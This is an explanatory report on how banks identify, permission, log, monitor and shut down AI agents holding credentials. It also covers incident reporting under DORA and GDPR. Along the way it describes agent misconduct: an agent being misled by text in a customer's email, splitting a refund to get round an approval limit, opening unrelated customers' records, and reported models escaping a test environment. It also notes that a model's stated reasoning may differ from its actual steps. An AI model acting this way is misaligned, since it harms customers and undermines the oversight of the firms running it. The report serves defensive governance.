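# Detecting and shutting down AI agents that hold credentials in banks and other regulated firms

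## AI agents and the credentials they hold

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps by using other systems, with limited human direction. Banks, brokers and other regulated firms now run agents that log in to mailboxes, ticketing systems and customer records to do work that a clerk would otherwise do. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written by Ruppert for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as moving from discussion into early practical use among FINRA's members. When an agent goes wrong, the firm has to notice, work out what the agent touched, and stop it. Each of these steps depends heavily on which credentials the agent holds and whose name it presents to other systems when it uses them.

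### Agents, chatbots and scripts

In an AI agent, a model chooses which actions to take as the work proceeds. A chatbot only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. A script does act, but it follows steps that a programmer set in advance, such as moving any message with "refund" in the subject line to a certain folder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used standards for signing in to online services, distinguishes agents in this way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, uses a similar definition, and its project excludes systems that only fetch documents to improve an answer.

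Besides the model, an AI agent has tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies. A tool is often an ordinary software interface with a written description. The description lets the model choose the tool when a task seems to need it.

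Instructions to an agent can also be vaguer than instructions to older software. When a clerk presses a button marked "issue refund", the click clearly records what the clerk wanted. An agent may get a long forwarded email thread with "please sort this out" at the top, and must infer both the task and how much it is permitted to do. South treats this ambiguity as a main reason agents need their own arrangements for identity and permission. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions, which makes a clean test run weaker evidence about an agent than about a script.

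### An invented example: the complaints agent

In a hypothetical example, a retail bank runs an agent in its complaints department. The agent reads a shared mailbox where customers send complaints, opens and updates tickets, looks up customer records, and can refund up to £50 without asking anyone. Larger sums and anything unusual go to a complaints handler called Dana. The agent is closest to the process automation agent in Ruppert's list of agent types, which runs a workflow across several systems and makes decisions within defined parameters.

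The complaints agent is modest by current standards, but it probably fails the test set by ASD's ACSC and its partners, which advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Although a £50 refund may count as low-risk, a customer's account history is hard to call non-sensitive.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

A credential proves to a system that its holder may enter or act. The most familiar kind is a password, and the quickest way to get the complaints agent working would be to give it Dana's. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, lists the problems with lending passwords to software. The software has to store the password, and it can reach nearly everything the person can reach for as long as the password lasts. To cut off one program, the owner has to change the password,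 which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any one program also exposes the whole account.

An API key is a long string that a program presents in place of a password, so Dana does not have to share hers. But as Fisher and Galluzzo point out in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, a static key does not prove who is using it, because any person or program with a copy can make the same calls. Such keys also tend to give access to a whole service rather than the few functions an agent needs, and firms often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

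OAuth replaces the shared secret with an access token, a credential that software presents with each request. An authorization server, which checks identities and grants permissions, issues the token. Each token has a scope, such as reading one mailbox, and a limited life. One example in the standards lasts half an hour. The mailbox or database checks the token and never receives a password.

Many jobs take longer than half an hour, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens. In Hardt's design, the agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the mailbox or the database. An agent's access may not end when its access token expires, because the agent can obtain another one with a refresh token or by signing in with its own key. Cutting off access early requires revocation, which makes a credential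 invalid before it expires.

Many access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends newer methods that tie a token to the rightful holder's cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy is much less useful.

### One complaint, step by step

A customer writes that the bank charged the same £30 fee twice. If the bank has set the agent up with its own key, the work might go like this:

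1. The agent already has a goal, which the bank wrote in advance: resolve complaints within the refund policy and pass the rest to a handler. The new message triggers it.
2. The agent's software proves its identity to the bank's authorization server and receives an access token for the shared mailbox.
3. The software sends that token to the mail server with a request for the message. The mail server checks the token and returns the text, which goes to the model. The model proposes looking up the customer.
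4. The software calls the customer database, with a token that permits reading. The record shows two identical charges.
5. The customer has attached a year of statements and hints at other errors. The agent starts a second agent to read them.
6. The model proposes a £30 refund. The software calls the payments system, then writes the outcome to the ticket.

The model proposes a step, the surrounding software makes the call and returns the result, and the model proposes another step. The model never accesses the mailbox or the database directly. Booth and colleagues draw attention to this loop, which can repeat many times within a single task.

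The second agent in step 5 is a sub-agent, which means that another agent started it and its authority derives from that agent. It needs to read one customer's statements but should not be able to issue refunds. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a way to do this, in which a program sends the authorization server the token it holds and requests a narrower one. South also describes token formats that let an agent narrow its own token and pass it on without contacting any server. Token exchange is somewhat slower than these offline formats, but it keeps control in one place, so the bank has more say over what the agents pass to one another.

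By the end, the bank's mail server has logged a read, its database a lookup, its payments system a £30 credit and its ticketing system a note. No single log contains the whole episode, so an investigator has to join the entries, most obviously by the name on each.

### Own identity and borrowed identity

An agent can have its own identity, with its own entry in the bank's directory and its own credentials. It can also use an employee's identity, in which case other systems identify it as that employee.

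An agent can borrow Dana's identity without being given her password, though NIST reports that handing over passwords has quickly become common. It can run on her laptop under her user account, or click through screens in a web browser where she has already signed in. South singles out browser agents because they bypass the controls that firms have built around tokens and software interfaces, and because their clicks are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

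The technical name for this is impersonation. Jones and colleagues say that when A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some context and the receiving system cannot distinguish A from B there. They contrast this with delegation, in which A keeps a separate identity and everyone understands that A is representing B. More generally, delegation means that an agent acts with authority passed on from a person or another agent. A token can record delegation by naming both the person whose authority is in use (the "subject") and the agent using it (the "actor"). South argues that firms should replace impersonation with such tokens.

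For the £30 refund, the choice leaves quite different traces in the payments log:

| How the agent signs in | Name on the refund | What an investigator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| With Dana's password or session | Dana | Someone or something using Dana's account made the refund |
| With its own identity | Complaints agent | The agent made it; a request from a person, if there was one, is recorded elsewhere or nowhere |
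| With a token naming both | Dana, with the complaints agent as actor | The agent made it on Dana's authority |

The first row is an example of what South calls the auditability gap. Dana may have issued the refund herself, or an agent may have issued it while she was away. The bank could try to infer which from timing or network addresses, but the log should have recorded it.

Real logs are less clear than the table suggests, and an agent with its own identity can still be hard to pick out in them. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an agent can have its own identity or a user account that makes it look like a member of staff to office software. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log records actions by agent identities as those of "service principals", its general term for non-human accounts, and actions by agents' user accounts as those of users. To tell whether an entry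 came from an agent, an administrator has to look up the account's identifier separately. Another Microsoft log, which records requests to its office services, does not distinguish agents from other kinds of identity.

Tokens with two names have a similar problem, because the second name helps only if the receiving system reads and records it. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across the common token types. That document is an individual proposal, not an agreed standard.

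Using its own identity suits the complaints agent for most of its work. A customer's email triggers the agent without any employee asking for anything, so a token naming Dana would record an authority she never gave. If Dana later asks the agent to check a customer's history for a case she is handling, a token naming both her and the agent is more accurate. South expects many agents to alternate between acting on their own and acting for an employee, and a log is reliable only if the credentials change to match.

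Each arrangement also carries its own permissions risk. An agent with its own identity may have wider access than some of the people who instruct it. A junior clerk who cannot open a colleague's bank account might get the agent to do it, a pattern that ASD's ACSC and its partners call the "confused deputy". An agent with delegated authority may instead reveal its user's information to people who aren't allowed to see it. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can see salaries because the officer can, and it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. The complaints agent writes to tickets that a whole department reads, so it could likewise reveal information that only Dana is allowed to see. OAuth is designed for one user per grant of authority, and South finds no popular protocol for agents that serve a group.

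### What an agent's identity should contain

South observes that an agent's identity today is often just a client ID, a label that the authorization server assigns to a piece of software and that reveals almost nothing about it. The white paper describes several fuller designs. South considers the most likely in the near term to be one that adds the agent's model, provider and version to a service account, the kind of non-human account that firms have long given to background programs. Another derives the agent's identity from a particular user's session, so that the two are distinct but inseparable. The remaining designs are for agents that work across organisations. One relies on trust agreements between separate identity systems, and another gives each agent its own portable identifier and cryptographic keys.

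The extended service account suits the complaints agent well enough. The version detail is useful because a bank that replaces the underlying model with a newer one may get different behaviour from an agent whose name, permissions and log entries look the same as before. The firm also needs to keep these details outside the token, in an agent inventory that lists each agent and its owner, permissions and tools.

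South judges that existing standards work well where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and where the agent works while its user is present. They may fall short when agents work across organisations, run for days on their own or start chains of sub-agents. In a chain, the last system to receive a request should be able to verify every delegation back to the person who first gave authority, including any limits added along the way. A payments system that receives only the final sub-agent's name cannot do this check.

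### What "regulated" adds

Any company would want to know which of its programs issued a refund, but a regulated firm also answers to an outside authority for how it supervises work, keeps records, protects customers' confidential information and reports incidents. These duties apply to the activity, whatever technology the firm uses for it. Ruppert writes that FINRA intends its rules for brokers to be technology neutral, and that they still apply when a firm uses generative AI. The invented bank would have different regulators and rules, but duties of these kinds are standard in banking too.

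Controls designed for human employees do not transfer easily to AI agents. Supervision is the clearest example. Ruppert warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory practices depend on. A manager can ask an employee who remembers the case why she refunded a fee. With an agent, the manager has only what the software logged and must judge whether that is enough to explain the decision.

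NIST singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny having acted. A refund issued under Dana's name that she never saw fails that standard, even if the log looks complete. Confidentiality can be breached earlier, at the lookup in step 4, if the agent opens the wrong customer's record and obtains information it had no reason to see. Incident reporting then requires the bank to establish whose records the agent opened and when. If the agent shared Dana's login, the bank must separate her lookups from the agent's before it can count the customers affected.

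## How firms govern their agents today

Agents are common in finance, though many firms are still testing them. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of the sector, 52% of respondents reported active use of agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% scaling agents up or using them to transform their business (*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, Reuters via CNA, June 2026). The largest US banks are further along. Reuters reported that all of them now use agents, in areas that include wealth management and payments (via the Hindustan Times, November 2026).

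Some of these agents have little freedom. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes one in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft published in June. The agent, run by a large international bank, looks for new patterns of fraud around the clock and proposes rules to catch them. It has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, but the bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The complaints agent has more freedom because it can send a customer £50 before anyone reviews the payment.

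The FSB draft and the November Reuters story contain much of the public detail on how banks govern agents, and neither names the banks. The FSB picked its case studies to illustrate its own advice. Reuters relied on unnamed banking and industry sources, and some of its details come from only one of them. The one serving banker it quotes by name, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, was talking about other companies' agents. The two sources are decent evidence that some banks use the controls below, but they don't show how many do. In its July reply to the FSB, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other market firms, wrote that many ways of governing agents are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly (GFMA, 2026).

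### Inventories and named owners

According to the FSB, some large international banks keep one central inventory of all their AI, in dedicated software that also tracks approvals and shows which models depend on one another. Some banks that use less AI use a spreadsheet instead. The record for each use of AI may include its purpose, risk rating, the people responsible and approvals. For agents, banks add an identifier, the tools the agent can use, its components and its guardrails.

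For the complaints agent, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent's own identity in the bank's directory |
| Purpose | Resolve complaints within the refund policy |
| Owner | Head of complaints |
| Model | Provider, version and date of the last change |
| Tools | Shared mailbox (read), customer records (read), tickets (read and write), payments (refunds up to £50) |
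| Sub-agents | Statement reader, limited to one customer's statements |
| Needs a person's approval | Refunds above £50 and anything unusual |
| Importance to the bank | Low |
| Risk | High |

The last two rows differ because the FSB treats importance and risk as separate questions. The bank could manage without the complaints agent for a week because Dana and her colleagues would answer the emails themselves. But the agent can open customers' records, so it could do serious harm if it went wrong. The FSB also warns about agents that perform minor tasks with access to a lot of sensitive data. A bank that rated its agents only by how much it depends on them would give this one too little attention.

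Some banks reuse an agent in several places. The statement reader, for example, might also suit the mortgage department, which checks applicants' spending. The FSB found that some of these banks record permitted uses and known risks for each agent as well as for each task. In the more mature organisations, this has become a form of "certification" in which the bank reviews an agent, approves it within defined boundaries, and enters its certified status and permitted scope in the inventory.

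This kind of certification is an internal approval that no outside body endorses. It saves the mortgage department from starting its review from scratch, but a reviewer who approved the statement reader for complaints has not considered what happens when its summaries feed into lending decisions. The FSB also notes elsewhere in the draft that agents can interact in ways nobody anticipated, so two agents that each passed review may still behave badly together.

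The owner's name matters most after something goes wrong. An investigator who finds a strange refund in the payments log can look up the agent's identifier and see whom to call. Corporate Compliance Insights argues for one accountable individual because the response tends to stall when a committee shares responsibility and no single member can act. The FSB says the people who monitor an agent after launch should not be the people who built it. In this case, that suggests the complaints department should monitor the agent, with the developers on call.

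Many organisations have not settled who is responsible, or have not told their staff. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and similar specialists, surveyed more than 3,400 such professionals worldwide. It asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. Some 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know.

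An inventory also covers only the agents that someone has entered in it. In a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organisations reported high confidence in their view of their own agents, yet 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about, so at least half gave both answers. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation environments and on language model platforms. A firm that searches hard will find more agents and may have good reason to feel confident afterwards, but if it keeps finding unlisted ones, its inventory may still be incomplete. GFMA describes a likely cause, which is that employees outside IT can now build automated tools with little or no code.

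Firms and regulators disagree more about how much an inventory should contain than about whether to keep one. GFMA accepts that inventories can help but asked the FSB to let each firm decide their scope, detail and format. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance, published in October, still includes documenting AI use among its 12 recommended practices.

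### Permissions limited to the task

The usual rule for access is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The FSB draft also applies this rule to sub-agents. The complaints agent needs to read customer records but not to change addresses, and the statement reader needs access to one customer's statements for a few minutes.

Reuters' sources, cited in a Hindustan Times story, say US banks are restricting the credentials they give agents, separating agents from critical systems and managing agents' access through the programmes they already use for employees. They say banks also keep test environments apart from the systems that run daily business. The sources attribute the recent tightening to incidents in July, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems.

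Where a bank enforces a limit matters as much as the limit itself. The simplest way to cap refunds at £50 is to write the cap into the agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but it may misread the policy or be misled by text in a customer's email. One of Reuters' sources concluded from the July incidents that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. A safer design puts the cap in the payments system, which rejects any refund above £50 from this agent, whatever the model proposes. The bank could also restrict the agent's refunds to accounts that paid the fee.

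The FSB draft suggests stricter options for payments. A firm can require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, or it can bar agents from payment systems and have a person carry out each transaction. The strictest option would remove most of the benefit of the complaints agent, since Dana would have to issue every £30 refund herself. A bank might reasonably accept the risk for small refunds but not for transfers.

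Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because a vague request may require a record that nobody expected the agent to need. An administrator who is tired of granting exceptions may give the agent broad access instead. As a partial remedy, the FSB draft mentions granting and withdrawing permissions as circumstances change. A bank could, for example, let the agent open a customer's record only while that customer has an open complaint. The draft also advises firms to watch for agents that query more databases or customer records than their task needs, because a permission that looked sensible at launch can prove too broad.

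Some banks also limit how long an agent can keep working, according to one of Reuters' sources, who gave no figures. An agent can renew a short-lived access token, so the bank needs a separate time limit in the software that runs the agent. If the complaints agent normally finishes a case in two minutes, the bank might stop it after ten and hand the case to Dana. That would catch a statement reader stuck in a loop.

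A time limit does little about fast mistakes. The agent can issue a wrong refund in under a second and a thousand overnight, each within its £50 limit, losing up to £50,000 in total. One person Reuters interviewed said banks are also limiting how much work an agent can do, which reduces the damage if it goes wrong. A cap of 100 refunds a day would limit the worst daily loss to £5,000, but a cap set too low would stop the agent on busy days when nothing is wrong.

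### Logs that the agent cannot change

A source told Reuters that banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. Investigators use these records to reconstruct an incident and work out which data and systems it affected. The Hindustan Times reports that banks are separating activity records, passwords and critical security controls more firmly from their agents, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of its actions. Some of these barriers already existed, and banks have tested, strengthened or extended them.

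The systems around the agent write the log. When the complaints agent requests a refund, the payments system makes its own entry and sends a copy to a store that the agent's credentials cannot open. The agent has no tool for deleting the entry. The surrounding software also holds the access token and attaches it to each request. The token never appears in the text the model reads, so a malicious email cannot trick the model into repeating it.

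The complaints agent writes one record itself, the note on the ticket. An investigator should treat that note as the agent's account of events and check it against the payments log. Some firms also keep a model's written reasoning, which calls for the same caution. The FSB advises firms to document an agent's reasoning at its decision points, but it also cites research showing that a model's stated steps may differ from the ones it used. The reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence of what happened than a bank system's record of a payment.

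Even good logs may sit in different places, as they do for the £30 refund. In a survey by Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how organisations share data, 61% of organisations could not produce a unified audit trail. Four sources told Reuters that banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. Every log would then name the employee instead of the agent.

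### Are agents like employees?

One of Reuters' sources said that banks are treating agents more like employees, with clearly defined credentials, permissions and limits. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that as firms use more agents, they could adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". GFMA objected that, although some controls may resemble those for staff, firms should focus on being able to trace what agents do, hold someone accountable and match oversight to risk. The FSB dropped the phrase "synthetic employees" from its final guidance of 15 October, according to a Reuters report on CNA. It now advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

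The disagreement here is smaller than the change of wording suggests. Credentials, permissions and limits are ordinary access management, and the FSB draft recommends all of them in passages that don't compare agents with staff. The remaining dispute is whether firms should also apply the rest of their approach to employees to agents, and the complaints agent is a useful test of that.

The comparison with a new employee works well for access. A new clerk gets an account in her own name, a manager, access to certain systems and a limit on what she can approve. The complaints agent needs all of these, and a bank that already has a process for granting them has no good reason to invent another. Starting the agent on supervised cases, as the bank would a trainee, is also sensible.

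Other controls on staff, such as the £50 limit, rely on facts about people that do not hold for the agent. A clerk who handles thirty complaints a day cannot lose much money through small refunds before someone notices, so the bank may never have needed a daily cap for her. Her manager can also judge from her good record how she is likely to perform next month, but the agent's record is a less reliable guide if the underlying model has changed since.

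Agents and clerks also have different incentives. Suppose a customer is owed £120. The agent, whose goal is to resolve complaints without involving a handler, issues three refunds of £40. A clerk could do the same, but she would probably recognise it as a way round the rule, and she would know that she could lose her job for it. The threat of dismissal does not deter the agent, so the bank has to block split payments in the payments system or look for them afterwards.

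The most important difference between agents and employees may be that agents never resign. When a clerk resigns, her last payday prompts the bank to close her account. No similar event prompts anyone to remove an agent's credentials, so if the bank moves complaints to a new system, the old agent may keep its credentials for years. Firms have apparently copied the hiring part of the employee model more successfully than the leaving part. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 59% of organisations clearly document what their agents are for and 68% review their permissions. Only 21% have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully.

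The FSB was probably right to drop the phrase. Calling an agent an "employee" is a useful reminder to give it an account, an owner and a limit, but it may also lead managers to assume that the agent has common sense, a stable character and some fear of consequences.

### What the readiness surveys measured

Several organisations have surveyed how well firms could handle an agent that misbehaves, but only one of these surveys is specifically about banks. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). They worked at banks of all sizes, and about six in ten were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. ISACA's poll covers many industries. ISACA (2026) released the European results separately, based on 681 responses from February.

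The other sponsors sell products or advice in this field. Kiteworks' December 2025 forecast report, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, is based on a survey of 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in 10 industries. The company surveyed another 459 people in the second quarter of 2026 for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report*. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of software and agents, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes.

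| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | Least prepared for regulatory reporting of AI failures | 38% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Least prepared on kill-switch protocols | 34% |
| ISACA, worldwide | Do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% |
| ISACA, worldwide | Could halt it within 60 minutes | 32% |
| ISACA, Europe | Do not know how quickly they could halt it | 59% |
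| ISACA, Europe | Could halt it within half an hour | 21% |
| Kiteworks, 225 people | Cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent | 60% |
| Kiteworks, 459 people | Have formally deployed an AI kill switch | 30% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Had at least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Deloitte | Have a mature governance model for agents | 21% |

Wolters Kluwer asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents chose one of four areas. About 38% chose regulatory reporting and 34% chose kill switches, which are prepared, single actions meant to stop an agent. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for deliberate attacks. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, adds the first two figures together and wrongly implies that most banks have no kill switch or cannot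 report a failure.

The 34% of respondents who chose kill switches as the area where they were least prepared were 79 individuals, not a third of US banks. Their answers also don't show how many banks have a kill switch. A respondent whose bank has a well-rehearsed kill switch might still choose it if the other three areas were in better shape, and one whose bank has none might choose regulatory reporting. Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) wrongly describes the 79 respondents as reporting that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

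The answers show that reporting and stopping worry bankers more than the other two choices. Wolters Kluwer did not offer detection as an answer, so the results don't show whether it worries them even more.

The same survey probably understates the share of banks without agents. Wolters Kluwer asked where agents carry the greatest risk without enough human control, and 13% answered that they had not deployed any. But a banker with no agents could reasonably have answered "lending", so the 13% is weak support for the company's conclusion that the vast majority of institutions are already deploying or planning agents.

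ISACA's figures also need care, because someone who answered "I do not know" may have a colleague who knows exactly how to halt the system. Some of these respondents may work where a shutdown takes five minutes. The answers therefore do not support the suggestion in ISACA's European release that at most organisations a faulty AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The question also covers AI systems in general, including chatbots that cannot take actions. Even so, ISACA polled auditors and security staff, who ought to know. In the full results, ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% could not say whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and a procedure that staff do not know is likely to be slow.

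Kiteworks asked more directly about agents and found that more organisations could monitor them than stop them. Between 56% and 59% had controls such as monitoring and human review, but only 37% to 40% had the means to contain an agent, such as a kill switch or a technical limit on what it can use data for. Frank Balonis, the company's security chief, reported these figures in TechInformed and recommended controls at the point where agents access data, which is close to what Kiteworks sells. His figures are also not quite consistent. He lists network isolation among the controls that 37% to 40% of organisations have, but then writes that 55% cannot isolate an AI system, which would leave 45% that can.

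A gap between firms' ability to monitor agents and their ability to stop them is still plausible, because monitoring can often run alongside an existing system, while a reliable stop requires changes to every system the agent uses. In the later Kiteworks survey, only 30% of organisations had formally deployed a kill switch. This does not form a trend with the earlier result, which measured whether organisations could terminate an agent quickly. Only 64% of organisations in the later survey had AI in production, and the others had less need of a kill switch. If every kill switch belonged to an organisation with AI in production, 47% of those organisations would have one.

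All of these surveys are self-reported. They are reasonable evidence of what specialists worry about and which controls they believe their firms have, but not of whether those controls work. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control, but a respondent could still count one as "deployed". Respondents may also mean different things by the same words. One firm's kill switch cancels a token, while another's ends every process the agent started. The Cloud Security Alliance's 65% figure likewise depends on what each organisation counts as an incident.

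The sponsor's interest is less of a concern because ISACA and Deloitte, which sell training and advice, and the software vendors also found large gaps. But all of them benefit when firms feel unprepared, and none checked the answers against a firm's systems. A timed drill would be far better evidence. The bank would order the complaints agent to stop in the middle of a case and measure how long it took until all refunds, emails and ticket updates stopped.

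Monitoring needs the same scrutiny as kill switches, because a firm that reviews its agents' activity once a month can truthfully tell a surveyor that it monitors them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 59% of organisations described their monitoring as periodic. An agent that can issue a thousand refunds overnight could do so between checks.

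## What counts as an incident and when it must be reported

Suppose the complaints agent issues hundreds of wrong refunds between two checks. Once the bank notices, it has to decide how serious the error is and whether to tell a regulator, sometimes within hours. Reporting to regulators was the most common weakness in the Wolters Kluwer survey.

### Events, alerts, near misses and incidents

A large bank's systems record millions of events a day, and almost none of them matter to a regulator. A bank might sort them like this:

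| Term | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Anything that happens in a system, such as a lookup or a refund | Nobody; the software records it |
| Alert | A signal from a monitoring system that something may be wrong | Software, using rules that staff set |
| Near miss | An event that would probably have caused harm if a control or luck had not stopped it | Security staff and the agent's owner |
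| Incident | An event that the firm has judged to have harmed, or seriously threatened, its systems, data, customers or duties | Security staff and the agent's owner |
| Reportable incident | An incident that meets a legal threshold for notifying an authority or the people affected | Compliance, legal or data protection staff |

Alerts and incidents can occur separately. The agent may trigger an alert by opening 60 records in a minute to clear a bank holiday backlog, even though no incident has occurred. If a customer phones to ask why she has received a stranger's bank statement, the bank has an incident that no alert revealed. A near miss can also be an incident if the threat was serious enough.

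Legal definitions depend less on the firm's judgement. The EU's law on technology risk in finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), defines an "ICT-related incident" as "a single event or a series of linked events" that the firm did not plan, that compromises the security of its systems and that harms its data or services (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). Springlex's *Article 5 Time limits for the initial notification* reproduces this definition. A leak can meet the definition before anyone at the bank knows about it.

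### When an incident is "major" under DORA

Banks have to report an ICT-related incident under DORA only if it is "major". The test is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that needs a licence, and it must usually meet at least two of six thresholds. In outline, these are:

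- **Clients and transactions:** more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of the service's usual daily transactions.
- **Reputation:** media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a loss of clients that materially affects the business.
- **Duration:** more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in technology that supports a critical function.
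- **Geography:** an impact in at least two EU countries.
- **Data:** damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that hurts the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** more than €100,000, including staff time, compensation and legal advice.

A successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems that may lead to data loss is major without a second threshold.

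### The deadlines

A firm may have to report the same incident to several authorities, each with its own deadlines. The table gives the first deadline under each rule. The US entries are the rules as regulators adopted or amended them in 2021 and 2023, so a firm should check for later changes.

| Rule | First deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after awareness | The firm classifies the incident as major |
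| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 72 hours, where feasible | The firm becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| US federal bank regulators (2021) | 36 hours | The bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its operations, or is reasonably likely to |
| SEC, Form 8-K Item 1.05, for listed companies (2023) | 4 business days | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors |
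| New York Department of Financial Services (amended 2023) | 72 hours | The firm determines that a qualifying cybersecurity incident has occurred |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), general duty | Immediately | The firm becomes aware of a serious matter, or has information that reasonably suggests one |

Slow classification can postpone a DORA incident report. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a bank that becomes aware of an incident at 9:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 11:00 must report it by 15:00 that day, four hours after classification. If the bank classifies it at 7:00 on Tuesday, it must report by 9:00, 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. But if it first classifies the incident as major at 10:00 on Wednesday, it has four hours from then, until 14:00. The bank must give the time of detection in its notification,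 so the authority can see how long classification took.

The bank must then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first one and a final report, including root causes, no later than a month after the latest intermediate report. Banks do not get the extra time over weekends that some smaller firms get for the first two reports. The text of DORA in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* also requires a bank to inform its management body of major incidents. Another provision that Hannes Snellman reproduces requires the bank to tell clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests.

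The 24-hour limit runs from when the bank becomes aware of the incident, which matters when monitoring is automated. A December 2023 draft (Better Regulation, *Article 6 Time limits for the initial notification and intermediate report*, 2023) counted from detection instead. If software raises an alert at 2:00 and nobody reads it until 9:00, the 24 hours would arguably have started at 2:00 under the draft. Under the final text, the bank has a good case that they start at 9:00, or somewhat later if the first reader cannot tell whether anything is wrong. Similarly, under the GDPR, EU data protection authorities treat a firm as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first.

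The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require firms to report only breaches likely to create a high risk for people (Mondaq, *Europe's Digital Omnibus*). The Council, which represents EU governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps both changes (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). For now, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold still apply.

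The Omnibus would also change where firms send their reports. The Commission wants one EU portal that would take DORA and GDPR reports, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, while the Council prefers a portal in each country. The part of the package already in force delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Clubic's *EDRi* notes. It did not change the deadlines in the table.

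In Britain, the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England will apply a joint reporting regime from 18 March 2027, under the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). The regime defines an "operational incident", sets reporting thresholds and provides for standard and enhanced reports, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*. The FCA has published guidance with examples of what firms should report. The UK GDPR sets a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches.

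### Four cases

In the first case, the complaints agent is investigating a fee and opens the records of the customer's husband and of two strangers with the same surname. Its permissions cover all customer records, so the database allows each lookup and probably raises no alert. Whether this is an incident depends on what "authorised" means. The bank should not consider a lookup authorised just because the credential worked, since a carelessly broad permission would then make any misuse legitimate. It would not accept that excuse from a clerk who looked up her neighbours. The bank should treat the agent's lookups as an incident if they form a pattern or expose sensitive details. It would rarely need to report a few of them, since nobody outside the bank saw the data, but it may still have breached the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits firms to the personal data they need.

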